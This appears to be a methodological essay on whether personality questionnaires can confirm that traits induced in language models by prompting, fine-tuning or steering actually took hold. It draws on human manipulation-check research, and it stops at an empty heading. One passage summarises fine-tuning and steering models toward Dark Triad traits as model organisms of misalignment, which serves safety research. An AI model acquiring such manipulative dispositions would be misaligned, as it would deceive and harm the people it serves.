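# Personality questionnaires as checks on traits induced in language models

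## How a trait is induced in a language model and measured with a questionnaire

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fill in personality questionnaires. If a researcher first tells the model what sort of person to be, its answers usually change to match. A number of experiments now rely on this. The researcher gives a model a personality, has it fill in a questionnaire to confirm that the personality took hold, and then observes how it acts in a game or a moral dilemma. Researchers disagree about how much the questionnaire proves.

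*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) followed this pattern with chat models from four companies, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The prompts set the model's agreeableness at a level from 1 to 9. The level 9 prompt put "extremely" before each of a list of agreeable adjectives, such as "kind" and "cooperative". The models also rated 300 statements about themselves, and their scores followed the prompted level. They then played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player receives $10 and offers a share to a second player. If the second player refuses the offer, both get nothing. The model played the second role fifty times for each combination of level and offer.

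Suppose the extremely agreeable model accepts an offer of $2. The prompt may have given it a general tendency to go along with people, which would also show in other games and in conversations where no money is at stake. Or the word "cooperative" in the prompt may only have made "accept" a likelier reply in this exchange. The model might also have accepted $2 without any prompt. We can't tell which from the high questionnaire score, because the same adjectives were in the prompt when the model filled in the questionnaire. If the model refuses the $2, it is unclear what the high score was measuring. The pattern leaves open whether a model that describes itself as agreeable will also choose agreeably, and whether it will do so because it is agreeable.

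An *induction* is any procedure meant to give a model a trait, and the *induced trait* is the intended trait, even if the model never acquires it. A model's *self-report* is its answers to questions about what it is like or what it would do, while a *behavioral task* is scored on the model's actual choices. A *trait-driven choice* is one that the induction changed through a general disposition, as in the first reading of the $2 case. A *manipulation check* measures whether a treatment changed what it was meant to change. A *questionnaire check* is a manipulation check in which the model answers a personality inventory about itself after induction.

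### Traits, the Big Five and the Dark Triad

Psychologists define a trait as a tendency in how someone thinks, feels and acts that holds across situations and over time. An agreeable person, for example, tends to be easy to deal with at work and at home, with strangers as well as friends, though not on every occasion. Consistency across situations is the part of the definition that matters most for language models. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) warn in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* that a model can answer an agreeableness questionnaire consistently and still not behave agreeably in other tasks. Such a model has a stable way of answering questionnaires, but that isn't enough to count as a trait.

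The most widely used list of traits is the Big Five. It grew out of the lexical hypothesis, the idea that the differences between people that matter in daily life end up as words in the language. Psychologists collected adjectives for describing people, had people rate themselves and others on them, and looked for adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. Five clusters came out:

- Extraversion: outgoing, energetic, talkative, assertive.
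- Agreeableness: kind, trusting, generous, forgiving.
- Conscientiousness: organized, self-disciplined, reliable.
- Neuroticism: anxious, tense, moody. Some researchers turn this scale round and call it emotional stability.
- Openness to experience: imaginative, curious, interested in art and ideas.

Each is a scale on which a person can stand anywhere from low to high, so nobody "is" one of the five.

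*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dark Triad as three traits that fall short of a clinical disorder and share a core of low agreeableness and low honesty, with a disposition to get what one wants while disregarding, or even provoking, harm to others. Machiavellianism adds strategic manipulation and flexible morals, narcissism adds grandiosity and a touchy ego, and psychopathy adds low empathy. Safety researchers are interested in these traits because deceit and manipulation are among the things they least want from an AI system.

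### The inventories and how to score them

A personality inventory is a list of short statements, or items, with a scale for rating each one. Researchers have mostly given models existing human inventories, changing little beyond the instructions.

The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) has items of the form "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The BFI-10 is a ten-item version for surveys when time is very limited. The IPIP-NEO is a free counterpart to a commercial inventory and splits the five traits into thirty narrower facets. The full version has 300 items. In *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits*, Sorokovikova, Fedorova and colleagues (2024) gave models the 120-item version, in one variant with an added instruction to answer as if the model were a person. The Short Dark Triad (SD3) is the usual questionnaire for the Dark Triad.

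| Inventory | Traits | Items | Items per trait | Most that one changed answer can move a trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | Big Five | 44 | 8–10 | 0.4–0.5 |
| BFI-10 | Big Five | 10 | 2 | 2.0 |
| IPIP-NEO | Big Five | 300 | 60 | 0.07 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | Big Five | 120 | 24 | 0.17 |
| SD3 | Dark Triad | 27 | 9 | 0.44 |

The last column is calculated from the number of items per trait. If a trait score is the average of its items on a scale from 1 to 5, an answer that flips from 1 to 5 raises the average by 4 divided by the number of items. A single odd reply can move a model's score from the middle of the scale to the top on the BFI-10, but it barely changes the score on the full IPIP-NEO.

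The rating scale is an agreement scale, often called a Likert scale. On the BFI, 1 stands for "strongly disagree" and 5 for "strongly agree". The IPIP-NEO also has five steps, labeled from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate".

Some items point the wrong way on purpose. "I get chores done right away" counts towards conscientiousness and "I break rules" counts against it. To score an item of the second kind, the researcher subtracts the answer from 6, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. This is reverse scoring. Here is an invented four-item agreeableness scale, with one model's invented answers:

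| Item | Direction | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| I go out of my way for other people. | direct | 5 | 5 |
| I am glad when others do well. | direct | 4 | 4 |
| I hold on to grudges. | reversed | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| I put my own interests first. | reversed | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The scored values add up to 18, and 18 divided by 4 gives an agreeableness score of 4.5. Without the reversal, the same answers would average 3.0, the middle of the scale, and the researcher would miss the trait.

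Reversed items are meant to catch respondents who agree with everything. A model that answered 5 to all four items above would be scored 5, 5, 1 and 1, which again averages 3.0. To reach the top of such a scale, a respondent has to take account of each item's meaning. *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (2024), which used the BFI to describe chatbots built for a Turing test, gives a very agreeable agent's answers as 5 on the direct items and 1 on the reversed ones.

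How well reverse-scoring protects a score depends on how many items are reversed, and the SD3 has few. According to *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), an experiment on Dark Triad traits, five of the 27 items are reverse-scored, and the total is the average of the three trait scores. A model that strongly agreed with every statement, regardless of content, would therefore score 4.26 out of 5, which is very high.

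### Three families of induction

The commonest way to induce a trait is to describe it in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it replies. Serapio-García and colleagues worked out the scheme that many later experiments borrow, including the one by Zakazov and colleagues. It starts from pairs of adjectives that mark the low and the high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion or "stingy" and "generous" for agreeableness. The full list has 104 adjectives. A qualifier in front of each adjective then sets the strength, in nine levels from extremely low to extremely high. For the pair "silent" and "talkative" the levels are:

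1. extremely silent
2. very silent
3. silent
4. a bit silent
5. neither silent nor talkative
6. a bit talkative
7. talkative
8. very talkative
9. extremely talkative

At level 4 of extraversion, the model receives a self-description that starts "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent". At level 7, the description is "extraverted, energetic, talkative", without qualifiers. The researchers took most of the adjectives from an older list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, matched them to the thirty facets of the IPIP-NEO, and had a psychometrician write new ones where a facet had none. They then used the IPIP-NEO to test whether the prompts worked. Matching the adjectives to the inventory's facets is a sensible way to cover a trait evenly, but it also makes the inventory a rather lenient test of the prompts.

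When a trait is induced with a prompt, the description of the trait stays in the model's input while it answers. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) prints one such prompt in full. It instructs the model to respond in a way that matches a list of ten adjectives, which begins "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy". The item "I get chores done right away" and the rating scale follow immediately. Anyone who can read English would know which number to give, even if they had never heard of conscientiousness. Fitz and colleagues also put the personality description before each question in their tests of knowledge and ethics, but it had less to do with a question about biology than with one about chores.

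Some prompts specify traits with numbers instead of adjectives. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, where "steering" means induction by prompt. They first measured GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the BFI-44 without any induction. Then they replaced one of the five resulting scores with 1 or 5, wrote all five into the prompt, and had the model play ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt during the game named the traits and gave their scores, but didn't describe what an agreeable person does, for example. The researchers used the inventory only to find the starting scores. If they had given it again after the induction, the prompt would have already contained the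 model's target score on the inventory's own scale.

Fine-tuning, the second family, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The researcher takes a finished model and trains it further on a small set of texts that carry the trait. Lulla and colleagues used filled-in questionnaires. Each training example asked how the model would respond to an item from an older inventory of Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy, and supplied the most extreme answer in the dark direction, either "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement" or the same with "disagree". The Machiavellian set had only 36 items, and the combined set for all three traits had about 140. The researchers reworded some items so that agreement and disagreement came up equally often, since otherwise a model might have learned just to agree. They also trained "light" counterparts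 on the opposite answers. With eight versions of each of seven base models, they had 56 models to test.

Fine-tuning has an advantage over prompting in that the input contains no trace of the trait. The fine-tuned model receives only an SD3 item and a request for a number, or only a dilemma. Lulla and colleagues also made sure that the SD3 shared no items with their training data, so the models couldn't pass by repeating memorized answers. Still, the models were trained to rate statements about themselves in the dark direction, and the SD3 also consists of rating statements about oneself. A high SD3 score is therefore weaker evidence of a disposition than it would be after training on, say, stories about manipulative people.

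The third family is steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes between input and output. To find a direction for agreeableness, researchers typically run the model on some prompts that express the trait and some that express its opposite, then take the difference between the resulting activations. Adding that difference during later use pushes the model towards the trait, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the opposite. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) reports steering a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, with one direction for each Big Five trait, and then having it play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. *Exploitation Without Deception* reports steering towards the Dark Triad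 and assessing the effect with five instruments, including the SD3.

Under steering, as after fine-tuning, the input text contains only the questionnaire item or the rules of the game. The added direction affects everything the model processes, in both the questionnaire and the task, until the researcher switches it off and the model returns to its original state. However, the direction may not capture a disposition. If it comes from prompts that describe the trait in words, it may reproduce much of the effect those words have on a model, even though they don't appear in the input.

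With any of the three, the input may also contain other text. If the model fills in the questionnaire and does the task in one conversation (a *same-session* design), its ratings are still in the input when the task begins. A model that has just rated itself 5 for "I value cooperation over competition" may then cooperate to be consistent with that answer. In a *separate-session* design, the questionnaire and the task each start from an empty conversation, and only the induction carries over.

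### How the practice began in 2022

The practice of using personality questionnaires to show that a trait has been induced in a model dates back to two 2022 papers, both on models that have long been obsolete.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) built the Machine Personality Inventory in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*. They took items from the IPIP-NEO family and a short form of the BFI, turned each into a statement about "you", and had the model pick one of five options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". They reported the mean and spread of the item scores for each trait, reasoning that a model with a real tendency should answer all the items for a trait alike after reversed items are rescored. To induce a trait, they started with a one-line instruction to be, for example, an extraverted person, and expanded it into descriptive keywords. The model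 itself then wrote a short portrait of such a person from the keywords, which they used as the prompt. With a portrait of an agreeable person, GPT-3.5's agreeableness score rose from 3.58 to the maximum of 5.00.

The researchers doubted that the inventory was enough, so they also had the induced models write short essays about what they would do or feel in everyday situations. They recruited 100 people online to judge whether the essays showed the trait, and most saw it. This test went further than a rating scale, but an essay about what one would do is still self-report.

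Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, worked with BERT and GPT-2, which could complete sentences but not follow instructions. They rewrote a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as sentences with a gap, such as "I am {blank} the life of the party", and took as the answer whichever of "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always" the model gave the highest probability. To induce a trait, they placed another sentence in front of the item. In their first experiment, that sentence was a completed questionnaire item, such as "I am *always* the life of the party." Scores tended to move in the expected direction, with a correlation between expected and observed change of 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2.

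They also noticed that the item in front was one of the ten that the model then had to answer, so the model could raise its score by copying a word. When they replaced the answer to that item with the model's original one, the correlations fell to 0.25 and 0.40, although they caution that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The correction removed only the exact repeat and kept the other nine items for the trait, which were about much the same things.

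## What a manipulation check can establish in experiments on people

Psychologists used manipulation checks on people long before anyone gave a questionnaire to a language model. They often want to study something they can't change directly, such as anger. An experimenter might show people a film meant to make them angry, but the viewers might just find it silly. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) recounts a 1953 warning by the social psychologist Leon Festinger that researchers can rarely take the success of such a treatment for granted.

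### Treatment, state and behavior

The experimenter expects a treatment, X, to change a psychological state, S, and that change to alter a behavior, Y. The manipulation check measures S. In the experiments on language models, X is the induction, S is the induced trait, Y is a choice in a game or a dilemma, and the questionnaire is the manipulation check.

In an invented experiment, half of 200 volunteers, picked at random, watch a film in which a landlord cheats an elderly tenant, and the other half watch a film about gardening. All of them rate how angry they feel from 1 to 7. Then they play a game in which they choose, from 1 to 10, how loud a blast of noise their opponent will hear.

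| Average | Landlord film | Gardening film | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger rating | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Noise level | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Because the experimenter assigned enough people to the films at random, she can attribute the difference of 1.5 in noise to the film, even without anger ratings. But the two films differ in many ways. She wants the ratings because random assignment alone doesn't show whether the landlord film worked by making people angry.

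### Four measurements with one name

Researchers use the name "manipulation check" for at least four different measurements, and a treatment can pass one of them and fail the rest.

The simplest check is an *attention check*, which shows whether participants noticed and understood the treatment. In *No Harm in Checking*, Kane and Barabas (2018) recommend factual questions because participants in online experiments may not be paying attention. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, a replication of an earlier experiment, includes a typical example. Participants read about an animal and then had to say whether it went to other paddocks, to a forest or to the butcher. Nine of them got at least one such question wrong. Hauser and colleagues describe a less obvious version, a question that seemed to be about sports but contained an instruction to click on something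 else. Over 30% of participants missed the instruction, and the experiment's treatment affected only those who had noticed it. In the film experiment, the question might be "What did the landlord do?", which someone could answer correctly without feeling angry.

The anger rating is a *state check*, which measures whether S itself changed. A state check can become an attention check without anyone noticing. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* discusses experiments in which people recall an event from their own lives to bring on a feeling, such as powerlessness. If the researcher then asks how powerless they were in that event, the answers show that they recalled the right sort of event, but not whether they feel powerless now.

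A *discriminant check* tests whether the treatment changed anything it wasn't meant to change. The landlord film may have made people sad, or annoyed at the experimenter, and either could affect how they play the game. To rule this out, the experimenter would also measure sadness and annoyance and hope to find no difference between the groups. In *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021) reviewed 175 studies from a leading social psychology journal and found that about 40% included some kind of check, but only about 5% tried to rule out unintended effects.

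Finally, *mediation* is the claim that S carried the effect of X to Y. To test it, the experimenter compares people who watched the same film and works out how much louder the noise gets with each extra point of anger. If the answer is 0.4 steps and the film raised anger by 2.8 points, anger would account for 2.8 × 0.4 = 1.12 of the 1.5 steps by which the film raised the noise. The other 0.38 steps would have come about in some other way.

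This calculation is less solid than it looks because the 0.4, unlike the 2.8, doesn't come from random assignment. Nobody assigned people within a group to be more or less angry. Irritable people may report more anger and also choose louder noise, whichever film they watch. That alone could produce a slope of 0.4, even if the anger from the film didn't affect anyone's choice. Hauser and colleagues point out that such an analysis is only correlational unless the researcher uses another manipulation to test the link between S and Y.

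They give an example from Stanley Schachter's experiments of the 1950s. A stern man in a white coat told participants that they were about to receive electric shocks. The participants rated their anxiety and then said whether they would rather wait alone or in company. In some follow-up experiments, the threat didn't significantly raise anxiety overall, and the randomly assigned groups didn't differ significantly in their wish for company. Schachter then regrouped the participants by how anxious they had said they were, and found the relationship he expected between anxiety and the wish for company. He may well have been right about anxiety, but the new groups weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them could have explained the result.

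### Are checks needed at all?

Harold Sigall and Judson Mills argued in 1998 that an experiment doesn't need a manipulation check to establish what its treatment changed. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017) restate the argument in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*. The argument depends on whether the result has another plausible explanation.

If nobody can think of a way for the landlord film to raise the noise except through anger, higher anger ratings add nothing to what everyone already accepts, and flat ratings don't undermine the effect on the noise. But there may be a rival explanation, such as that the film got people worked up and they would have pressed any button harder. Higher anger ratings don't rule this out, since the film may have made people both angry and worked up, with only the second affecting the noise. Nor would flat ratings confirm it, because the scale may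 be a poor measure of anger.

Sigall and Mills allowed one exception, for experiments in which the treatment has no effect on behavior. If both groups had chosen the same noise level, the experimenter would want to know whether the film had failed to anger people or whether angry people don't make more noise. Higher anger ratings would point to the second explanation. A check should therefore be most useful in language model experiments where the questionnaire scores change and the choices don't. But Fayant and colleagues doubt even this exception, because the ratings may reflect something that merely accompanies anger. In that case, the experimenter still wouldn't know whether the film had changed anger itself.

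Of 101 psychology researchers whom Fayant and colleagues surveyed at a conference in 2016, about 78% thought a manipulation check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. But they apparently had more confidence in a check that could be added than in one already done. Each read a summary of an experiment on whether a likeable speaker is more persuasive. When the summary mentioned no check, 71% said that adding one would allow the conclusion that likeability was the cause. When the summary included a successful check, only 40% said that it allowed this conclusion.

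Hauser and colleagues raise a different objection, that a check can alter the process it is meant to measure. Rating your anger may change how angry you are or how you interpret it. They cite experiments in which sadness lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but not if the researcher had first asked about their feelings. In another case, people who rated their anger had different cardiovascular responses to a provocation from people who didn't. But if researchers wait until after the task to ask for the rating, the anger may have faded, or people who have just blasted an opponent with noise may infer that they must have been angry.

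Researchers can test directly whether a manipulation check affects the results by running the experiment with and without it, which takes four groups instead of two. Hardly anyone does this. Hauser and colleagues looked at 614 articles in five psychology journals and found a check in 204. In 180 of those, the check was a verbal measure that always came at the same point in the procedure, so those studies couldn't show whether it had affected the results.

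Verbal ratings are also vulnerable to *demand characteristics*, the cues in an experiment that reveal what the researcher expects. The term goes back to a 1962 paper by Martin Orne. A question about anger straight after a film about a crooked landlord is a rather obvious cue. Hauser and colleagues describe a participant who isn't scared by a film but rates herself as scared because she can tell it was meant to be frightening. The treatment then passes the check although her fear hasn't changed. The same cue may also influence how she behaves in the next task.

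Researchers often rely on a treatment or a check without evidence that it works. David Chester and Emily Lasko examined 348 manipulations from published social psychology experiments. Roughly 42% came with no evidence of validity, according to VCU News' *An untested foundation*. Only about a third had a manipulation check, and many of these checks were a single self-report question.

The checks that researchers report also pass very often. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral dilemmas, includes 58 effects from studies with a check, and researchers reported that the check succeeded for 56 of them. The effects from studies with a successful check weren't significantly different from the rest. Perhaps the treatments nearly always worked, but researchers may also leave failed checks out of their papers or use checks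 that are hard to fail.

### The case for keeping them

Fiedler and colleagues defend manipulation checks on logical grounds. The hypothesis that a change in S leads to a change in Y predicts nothing about an experiment in which S didn't change. Without a check, a failure to replicate is therefore ambiguous, because the hypothesis may be wrong or the treatment may not have changed S this time.

They also think planning a proper check makes researchers consider what else a treatment might be doing. In some experiments, for example, people who think about death become more politically conservative, which the researchers attribute to thoughts of mortality. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that a more general sense of incompleteness could be responsible, since interrupting people during a task may have a similar effect. A check that measured only thoughts of death wouldn't reveal this.

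To explain what makes a check informative, they use Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the data if it is false)

The same rule applies to the check itself. Suppose the experimenter thinks the landlord film is as likely as not to anger people. If anger ratings would rise 90% of the time when it does and 30% of the time when it doesn't, a rise brings the odds that the film angers people to 3 to 1. But if participants can guess what the film is for and would report anger 90% of the time either way, a rise leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

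The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Fiedler and colleagues agree that blatant self-ratings are a poor check, and Hauser and colleagues don't want researchers to stop validating their treatments. Both recommend piloting the treatment, and both prefer measures whose purpose participants can't see. To check whether a treatment had made people focus on gains or on avoiding losses, for example, Fiedler and colleagues looked at which words people found in a crossword puzzle. When a researcher describes a personality to a model and then immediately gives it an inventory, the inventory looks much more like the checks that both sides criticize.

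### What changes with a language model

Some of these problems are easier to solve with a language model. A person can't undo having rated her anger, but a model can be given the check in a separate session, where it can't affect the task. This is like running a pilot study on exact copies of the participants. Running the task both with and without the check takes only some extra computing time.

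Attention checks and state checks are harder to separate in language models than in people. A person shown a film meant to make her angry rates her anger after the film ends, whereas a personality prompt is still in the model's input when it answers the questionnaire. A model that answers in line with its prompt has understood the prompt, but it may not have acquired any disposition. The problem is smaller with fine-tuning and steering, which leave no description of the trait in the input.

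In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) notes that models can't be blinded to the experimental condition as people can. Lin describes an experiment that varied a product's price. When the price was $8 instead of $5, the model seemed to infer that competitors' prices and other market conditions had also changed, and at first it became more likely to buy as the price rose. A personality prompt may likewise lead a model to assume much more about a character than the researcher specified.

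Demand characteristics also work differently with models. A person's wish to give the experimenter what she wants makes it harder to find out whether that person is angry. But a prompt that tells a model to answer as an agreeable person would is itself a demand, and the researcher wants the model to comply with it. Lin similarly points out that prompts that specify a task too strongly may measure how well a model follows instructions.

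A more basic difference is that nobody doubts people can be angry, so the film experimenter only has to find out whether this film angered these people. The experiments on language models are supposed to settle, among other things, whether a model can have a trait such as agreeableness, beyond a way of answering questions about it. Lin relies here on an account of validity by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, which requires that the attribute exist in whatever the researcher is measuring and that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Researchers who use a questionnaire as a check on a model assume that the first condition is met.

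Lin's *dual-validity framework* combines standards from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, for what a score means with standards from causal inference for when an experiment justifies a claim about cause and effect. Psychologists have mostly developed the two separately. A model's questionnaire score after an induction has to meet both, because researchers treat it as a measure of the trait and as an effect of the induction. If the score doesn't measure the trait, even a well-controlled experiment in which the prompt raises the score is not evidence about the trait. Lin asks for more evidence for stronger claims. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts mainly has to show that it sorts them accurately and reliably, while one who says that a model has a personality also has to show that the word "personality" applies to the model.

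Manipulation validity, as Lin calls it, is the part of the framework most relevant to inductions. To put a model under social pressure, a researcher might write "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" People give in to such pressure because they want to belong or fear being left out. If the model agrees more often, it may do so only because statements like this tend to go with agreement in its training data. In that case, the manipulation would have changed the output without engaging the intended mechanism. Similarly, a prompt for agreeableness could raise a model's questionnaire score and change its offers in a game without producing any general disposition. The prompt (X) would affect both measurements directly, not through a disposition (S).

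Lin describes a manipulation of this kind as one that shifts "text associations or token probabilities" instead of producing the intended psychological mechanism. This contrast isn't quite right, because anything that changes what a model writes changes its token probabilities (the probabilities it gives to each possible next piece of text), and a real disposition would have to work through them too. A better test is whether the change also appears in tasks that have nothing in common with the prompt except the trait. If it does, a disposition becomes more plausible, whether or not the model feels anything. If the change appears only in tasks that share vocabulary with the prompt, the wording is probably enough to explain it. This test fits Lin's proposal to look for "computational analogs" of human traits. For conscientiousness, such an analog might be answers that are systematically organized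 and keep to the goal, with no assumption of self-discipline.

Mediation is harder to test in a model than in a person. The slope of 0.4 in the film experiment came from differences between people who had watched the same film. Lin warns against analyzing a hundred runs of one model with one prompt as if they were a hundred people. In a separate-session design, the researcher can't pair individual ratings with individual choices, since they come from unrelated runs. In a same-session design she can, but the rating itself may affect the choice. She could instead compare average scores and average choices across several strengths of the prompt, but these will tend to rise and fall together whenever the prompt affects both, whether or not a trait mediates the effect. She would need a way to change S without using the prompt. Steering comes closest, provided that the direction she adds corresponds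 to the trait and not just to the words that describe it.

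## How the questionnaire check is run on models and what counts as passing

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested whether people prefer a chatbot whose personality resembles their own. They had 1,000 people discuss a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5 prompted to be either extraverted or introverted. To check the two prompts, they had the model answer the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the BFI-44, on the five-point scale that people use. Over ten runs with each prompt, the mean score on the twelve extraversion items was 5.00 with the extraversion prompt and 1.27 with the introversion prompt.

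This is a clear pass by most standards, but researchers run the check in different ways and disagree about what a model has to do to pass.

### Setting up the check

Researchers should give the questionnaire to the same model whose behavior they go on to study, under the same induction, but they don't always do so. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, chose a task partner from six candidates, each presented only as a short personality description. Five of the descriptions were high in one Big Five trait each, and the sixth was balanced. For the check, the model took on each of the six personalities in turn and answered the BFI-10. In the first experiment, however, the choosing model was given no personality and the candidates never did anything, so the scores describe agents that played no part in it. In the second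 experiment, the choosing model was given one of the five high-trait personalities, so the check applies to it directly.

Researchers usually give the questionnaire in a separate session. Wang and colleagues used 30 of their 477 model calls for the 30 questionnaires, so the model answered all ten items in a single call. A model that answers a whole inventory at once can make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones, which researchers can prevent by asking each item separately. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether personality prompts reduce social bias. They limited each reply to eight tokens (short pieces of text), so they seem to have asked for one rating at a time.

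Chat models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different ratings, and researchers therefore repeat the questionnaire. Feng and colleagues ran it fifteen times per condition. Bin Tareaf (2026) ran it only three times in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, which simulates social networks of a hundred AI agents each.

Models sometimes refuse to rate themselves, so some answers may be missing. Without a personality prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused 37 of the 1,500 items that Feng and colleagues gave it. They calculated a trait score only if at least 14 of the trait's 16 items had valid answers, so they discarded five of the fifteen questionnaires.

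The researcher then needs something to compare the score with. Eder and colleagues compared their two prompts with each other, but report no scores for GPT-5 without a personality prompt. They note that language models tend to score as extraverted. If GPT-5 would have scored 4.5 without either prompt, the introversion prompt caused nearly all of the difference. Feng and colleagues also tested the model without any induction, so they could see how much each prompt had changed its scores.

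A study can also skip the questionnaire and rely on earlier work. Han, Kwon and Gratch did this in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), using prompts that told a model, for example, that it was a highly extraverted person. They write that previous work had validated such prompts with the BFI-10, but they cite a 1999 chapter on the Big Five in people. They adapted their wording from experiments on models, however, including the one by Serapio-García and colleagues. Even so, a pass with one wording on one model is weak evidence that a different wording or another model would pass.

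Han and colleagues instead measured the personality that came across in dialogues, using word counts, a trained classifier and a language model that rated each conversation on the five traits. In the language model's ratings, dialogues prompted for high and low levels of a trait differed more in casual chat and in a joint decision than in a refund dispute or when an agent had to comfort someone. A questionnaire given in an otherwise empty conversation couldn't have revealed this variation between situations.

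| Experiment | Inventory | Questionnaires per condition | Score compared with | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eder and colleagues | BFI-2 | 10 | the opposite prompt | a clear difference |
| Wang and colleagues | BFI-10 | 5 | the other descriptions | a higher score on the marked trait |
| Feng and colleagues | HEXACO, 100 items | 15 | the model without induction | high above default, default above low |
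| Bin Tareaf | IPIP-NEO-120 | 3 | the level asked for | rank correlation of 0.60 and a shift of 1 point |
| Han and colleagues | none | none | nothing | earlier validation |

HEXACO is a six-trait alternative to the Big Five. The extra trait is honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed.

### A difference between conditions, and why the effect size is so large

The most common standard is that the score should differ between conditions. Eder and colleagues express the difference as an effect size, Cohen's *d*, and report a value of 15.44. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

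d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how far individual scores tend to lie from their mean. It was 0.00 for the extraversion prompt and 0.34 for the introversion prompt. With two groups of the same size, the pooled SD is the square root of the average of the two squared SDs:

pooled SD = √((0.00² + 0.34²) ÷ 2) = √0.0578 ≈ 0.24

d = (5.00 − 1.27) ÷ 0.24 = 3.73 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 15.5

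The small discrepancy with 15.44 comes from rounding in the published figures.

A *d* of 15.44 is only possible here because the denominator is tiny, since two means on a scale from 1 to 5 can't be more than 4 points apart. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large, but in a study of people the denominator reflects how much people differ from one another. Here it reflects how much one model's answers change when it gets the same prompt again, which is very little. With the extraversion prompt they didn't change at all. The mean was 5.00 with no spread, so all 120 answers, twelve items in each of ten runs, were at the extraverted end of the scale. Answers can't go beyond that end, which also keeps the spread down.

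A trivial shift can therefore produce a large *d*. Suppose a prompt raises two of the twelve items by one point each, so the score rises by 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17. Suppose also that nine of the ten runs in each condition are identical, and the tenth is one point higher on a single item. The SD is then 0.026 in both conditions, and *d* is 0.167 ÷ 0.026, or about 6.3. Making the model's replies less random would raise *d* further without making the model any more extraverted. If every run were identical, the pooled SD would be zero and *d* would be undefined.

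For the same reason, values of *d* from different experiments are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues cite values of 4.2 to 6.3 from an earlier experiment that gave GPT-4 hundreds of personas. The difference between those values and GPT-5's doesn't show that GPT-5 took on its personality three times as strongly.

The raw shift should always appear beside *d*. A shift of 3.73 out of a possible 4 points means that the model moved almost from one end of the scale to the other, while a shift of 0.17 points would mean that it hardly moved. The shift can also be divided by the standard deviation (SD) among people, so that the result, unlike *d*, doesn't depend on how repetitive the model is. Feng and colleagues do this with the SDs of 25,914 people who had answered the same HEXACO inventory. If the SD of extraversion among people were 0.8, a plausible figure for a five-point scale, the shift of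 3.73 points would be 4.7 human SDs, which is still enormous.

### Repeated runs are not participants

Lin's warning against treating repeated runs as different people also applies to the questionnaire check. Ten runs of GPT-5 with the same prompt differ only in the random choices made while generating the reply, whereas ten introverts have different genes, upbringings and jobs, so if all ten behave in some way, other introverts probably do too.

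The standard error measures how precisely a researcher knows a mean. For 10 runs of the introversion prompt, it is 0.34 ÷ √10, or about 0.11. With 1,000 runs, it would be about 0.011. The extra runs would give a more precise mean score for this model with this prompt, but they would add no evidence about a differently worded introversion prompt or about another model. For a claim about introversion prompts in general, the sample is one prompt and one model, regardless of the number of runs.

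Significance tests on repeated runs have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues report p-values of 0.0031 or lower for their BFI-10 results, counting the five questionnaires for each description as separate observations. These p-values make it unlikely that the differences are due to randomness in the replies, but they don't show that another description of a conscientious agent would have worked as well.

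Bin Tareaf deals with this problem in an analysis of how openness and agreeableness together affect the spread of opinions in a simulated society. Bin Tareaf ran each of nine combinations of the two traits eight times. Calculating p from all 72 runs would have treated random variation between runs as new evidence, so Bin Tareaf used the nine averages and got a much higher p of 0.030. Questionnaire checks would benefit from the same method, with several wordings of each induction and one average per wording.

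### Rank correlation with the target

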